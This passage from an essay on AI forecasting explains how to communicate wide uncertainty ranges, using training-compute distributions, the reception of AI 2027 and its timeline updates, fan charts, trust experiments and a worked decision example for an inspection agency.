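| Forecast | 5th percentile 45, median 81, 95th percentile 148 |
| What counts | Models in Epoch AI's notable models database |
| Models with no compute figure | Leave out of the main count and report separately |
| Dates to check | End of 2029 and end of 2030, to allow for reporting lag |
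| Score | Interval score on a log scale |

The last four rows require decisions that are easier to make fairly before the outcome is known. If the count were 40 and another 20 large models had no figure, people could decide whether to include those models based on whether they liked the forecast. Wording matters even more for capability forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

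The outcome data need dates too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e, and the later estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Dean's figure of 18 million looks too high compared with the first estimate and too low compared with the second. The first estimate was probably lower because it left out most of Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore state which version of the data they used and recalculate the score when the data change.

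## Communicating a wide range

Readers often remember only one number from a forecast, so the forecaster should choose it carefully. In the worked example, the largest training run at the start of 2030 has a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP and a log standard deviation (σ) of 1.69. Its mean and its mode, the single most likely value, follow from those two figures:

- mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 8.7 × 10^29 FLOP
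- mode = median × e^(−σ²) ≈ 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP

The forecast's mean is about 70 times its mode. The distribution is symmetrical on a log scale, so a run ten times as large as the median is as likely as one a tenth as large. In FLOP, however, the larger run is above the median by nine times the median's value, while the smaller run is below it by only 0.9 times that value, so the large runs pull the mean up. The mode is low because half of the probability lies between zero and the median, while the other half is spread over values many times larger.

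| Number | Value (FLOP) | Chance that the run is larger | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1.2 × 10^28 | 95% | Guessing the exact value, when every miss is equally bad |
| Median | 2.1 × 10^29 | 50% | Describing a middle case |
| Mean | 8.7 × 10^29 | 20% | Adding up expected totals |
| 83rd percentile | 1.1 × 10^30 | 17% | Planning capacity when a shortage costs five times as much as a surplus of the same size |

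The mode is a poor summary here because it is below the bottom of the 80% interval. It also depends on the scale, since the most likely value of the logarithm of compute corresponds to the median, which is 17 times higher than the mode. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, criticised the Bank for using the mode as its central projection. That choice implies an "all-or-nothing" view of errors, and it underestimated average inflation.

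The date of a milestone may have no mean, because a date can't be averaged with "never". Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach forecast, for example, gives a 9% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never. Forecasters therefore usually report medians, but subtracting one median date from another can give a misleading estimate of the time between two milestones. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave median dates three years apart for the Automated Coder and for AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task, but a median of only about 1.25 years for the wait between them. The two figures are consistent because both stages have a long tail of slow outcomes.

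### How readers took AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. That year was the team's mode, but when they published the scenario in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the work began, and moving the events later would have required a lot of rewriting.

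*AI 2027* originally noted in a footnote that the medians were later than the scenario. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a one in five chance of moving faster. Many people still took the year in the title as the central forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the name had drawn more attention to the exact year than the team expected. In November 2025, the team added a note about the mode and the medians to the foreword.

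The confusion grew when the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" the timeline. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, or with the model's output when every input is set to its median. That output can differ considerably from the simulation's median.

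Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved later by about two and a half years, to December 2030, and the most likely year had moved by only one or two. Comparing the new median with the middle of 2027 instead suggests a delay of about three and a half years. The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, but they overstated the change and implied that the team had once been confident in 2027.

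Another weakness of always following the most likely path, which Lifland described in the interview, is that the story becomes unusually uneventful. Suppose some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97^36 ≈ 67%.

The project may be inviting the same misreading again. The headline of its November 2026 update says it looks like the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all. People who see only the headline will miss two qualifications in the text, where Lifland and colleagues call a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 likely, not certain, and assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

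### What a published range should state

A range is hard to use without its percentile levels, the inputs that vary inside it, the assumptions held fixed, its date and its conditions. For the training-run example, a short table is enough:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Range | 2.4 × 10^28 to 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP, from the 10th to the 90th percentile |
| Varies inside the range | Cluster cost, chip speed and price, utilisation, run length |
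| Held fixed | No correlation between inputs; no separate limit on power, chips or data |
| Date | Most inputs from May 2025 |
| Condition | No law or agreement restricts large training runs |

Percentiles can reveal agreement that medians hide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder in August:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
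|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three nearly agree on how soon the milestone could arrive but differ by 40 years on how late it could be, so someone preparing for an early arrival can mostly ignore the dispute. All the dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically possible, so a reader who expects regulation or a pause would expect later dates.

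The publication date matters too. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, about two years later than the median in this table. An article that quotes either forecast without its date could make him seem to contradict himself.

An unstated condition can change a reported probability even when the underlying forecast stays the same. Until January 2024, Epoch AI scaled its Direct Approach distribution so that all of the probability fell before 2100, which made its figures conditional on transformative AI arriving this century. The current results put 91% of the probability before 2100, so the same scaling would raise the chance of arrival by 2030 from 57% to about 63% (57 / 0.91).

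Assumptions held fixed can also cause most of a forecast's error. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts take a path for energy prices as given. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) cited the Bank's finding that changes in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, along with other global factors, explained much of its largest forecast error, in late 2022. Compute forecasts could have the same problem if they fix a path for cluster cost, as each of Epoch AI's model-count scenarios does.

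### Charts and their misreadings

A fan chart shows a forecast as bands that widen over time, with darker shading for more likely values. The Bank of England adopted it because many readers misread its earlier chart. Britton, Fisher and Whitley explain in *The Inflation Report projections* that the earlier chart had a central line inside a single shaded area. The area extended from the line by the average size of past errors, so inflation should have fallen inside it only a little more than half the time. Many readers took its edges as upper and lower limits, and they paid too much attention to small movements in the line.

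The fan chart that replaced it in February 1996 uses shaded bands instead of a central line. The darkest band holds 10% of the probability, and each further pair of bands adds another 10% until the shading covers 90%. Readers can still mistake the outer edge for a limit, because the chart leaves the remaining 10% unshaded.

Two fan charts of the same forecast can also look very different. The Bank started each band at the mode and moved outward to points of equal probability density. For the training-run example in FLOP, this rule gives an 80% band of about 1.7 × 10^26 to 8.7 × 10^29. Nearly all of the other 20% is above the band, whereas the interval in the table above leaves 10% at each end. The band also starts below the size of training runs that developers have already completed. Percentile bands are much easier to interpret for skewed forecasts of compute, and Wallis proposed a similar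 change for inflation forecasts.

The bands apply to each date separately. If the outcome has an 80% chance of being inside the band each year and the years are independent, it has a 33% chance of staying inside for all five years. If growth is constant but unknown, a path that starts near the middle tends to stay there, and the chance is closer to 80%. A forecaster who wants readers to judge whole paths should directly calculate the probability that a path stays inside the band throughout.

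The choice of axis affects which half of the distribution people notice. On a linear axis that ends at the 90th percentile, the lower half is cramped, with the 10th percentile about 1% of the way up and the median run only 12%. A log axis shows both halves equally well but makes large additions look small. The step from a $30 billion cluster to a $173 billion one takes up the same space as the step from $173 billion to $1 trillion, although the second costs almost six times as much. A log axis is better for showing uncertainty in compute, and dollar or gigawatt labels at a few points help readers judge the amounts.

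A cumulative curve shows the probability that a milestone has happened by each year. Readers often mistake the curve's height for the probability that the milestone happens in that year alone. Epoch AI's 2023 curve reaches 85% in 2050, but it rises by only 28 percentage points between 2030 and 2050, so the probability for each year in that period averages 1.4%. The milestone is most likely to arrive when the curve is steepest.

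Sample trajectories are individual simulated histories drawn as separate lines. They can show a boom followed by a stall, a pattern that the bands of a fan chart hide. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) studied similar displays on hurricane maps. People who saw a widening cone could mistake its width for the size of the storm. Those who saw a set of possible tracks understood the spread better, but could give too much weight to a single track when judging the risk at one location. *AI 2027* in effect shows only one trajectory. Small samples can also miss rare outcomes. If 20 histories are drawn at random, there is a 44% chance that none comes from the most extreme 4%.

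Interactive tools let readers replace assumptions they doubt, but many people will see only the default settings. The AI Futures Project's website by default showed a forecast based on Lifland's inputs and labelled it as Lifland's. Several newspapers still attributed it to Kokotajlo, the better-known forecaster, and the project later made Kokotajlo's inputs the default. Tools can also stop working. Epoch AI disabled the controls on its 2023 forecast when it updated its website, though the code is still available.

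The Bank of England itself has moved away from fan charts. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, he found that the charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little public attention, and he recommended dropping them. The Bank accepted all of the review's recommendations, and its April 2026 report contained three scenarios and no central forecast. Former members of its rate-setting committee defend the use of scenarios in Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*.

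Taylor, a current member, argues that fan charts at least showed uncertainty and skew, and that scenarios can't provide a baseline probability distribution. Bernanke's complaint about public attention is a good reason not to lead a press release with a fan chart. But a reader who needs the probability of an outcome can estimate it from one.

### Ranges, words and trust

Forecasters sometimes leave out a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested whether giving a range has this effect. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000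 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows their average ratings.

| Text | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without significantly reducing their trust in it. The verbal statement reduced trust in both the number and the writers. When the researchers pooled four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and had almost no effect on trust in the source. A verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations.

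The results were similar outside the laboratory. On the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the estimate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not measurably change trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (2021) reports a survey experiment in which 10,519 people saw COVID-19 statistics. For both current figures and projections, adding a range slightly lowered trust in the numbers but did not affect trust in their source.

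The word "estimated" is not a substitute for a range. Participants who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the number was as certain as participants who read "116,000" did. The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* reports that the best results came from combining the word with a range. For the training run, that would be "an estimated 2 × 10^29 FLOP (80% chance of being between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^30)".

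These experiments give less reason to think that people understand how wide a range is. Van der Bles and colleagues halved the unemployment range for some participants and doubled it for others, which hardly changed how uncertain they thought the figure was. The ranges were also much narrower than those for AI compute. The widest, from 17,000 to 215,000, spanned a factor of 13, compared with 75 for the training run. Most readers probably learn from a published range that a forecast is uncertain, but not how uncertain it is.

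The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, "likely" as at least 66%, "unlikely" as at most 33% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. It uses a separate scale, from very low to very high, for its confidence in a finding. Defining the terms makes IPCC authors consistent with each other, but most readers don't know the definitions. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), a study covering 24 countries, found that people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term reduced the gap.

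An AI forecaster who has calculated a probability should state it. In the worked example, a run above 10^30 FLOP has an 18% chance, which the IPCC would call "unlikely". The same word would cover 12% and 32%, which could lead to different decisions.

### Turning a wide range into a decision

A range spanning a factor of 75 can still be useful to planners, even though nobody can build a power station or staff an agency for both ends. Most decisions depend on whether the run passes some level, not on its exact size, and a wide distribution can show clearly how likely that is.

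Suppose a government agency must decide now whether to prepare to inspect a model trained with more than 10^29 FLOP by the start of 2030. Preparing costs $20 million. If such a model arrives and the agency isn't ready, emergency measures will cost $100 million. The agency should prepare if the probability of such a run is above 20 / 100 = 20%. The worked example gives that probability in three steps:

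1. The threshold's log distance from the median is ln(10^29 / (2.1 × 10^29)) ≈ −0.74.
2. Dividing by the log standard deviation gives −0.74 / 1.69 ≈ −0.44.
3. About 67% of a bell curve is above that point.

The agency should therefore prepare. It can check how much this conclusion depends on disputed assumptions by repeating the calculation with the alternatives from the earlier sections. The table also includes a threshold of 10^30 FLOP.

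| Assumption | Chance of a run above 10^29 FLOP | Chance of a run above 10^30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 67% | 18% |
| $30 billion to $1 trillion is a 90% interval for cluster cost | 70% | 14% |
| Top of the 80% cost interval is $300 billion | 54% | 5% |
| Power limits one run to 16 GW | 67% | 0% |

At 10^29 FLOP, every version is far above 20%, so the agency doesn't need a narrower forecast. The answer would change only if the agency became confident that the largest cluster would cost less than about $36 billion. At 10^30 FLOP, every version is below 20%, and the agency can wait.

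The objection is correct for some decisions. If being unprepared for a run above 10^30 FLOP would cost $200 million instead of $100 million, the agency should prepare at any probability above 10%. It should then prepare under the first two versions and wait under the last two. Better evidence about budgets and power supply could settle the question, and the agency should be willing to pay for that evidence before committing the $20 million.
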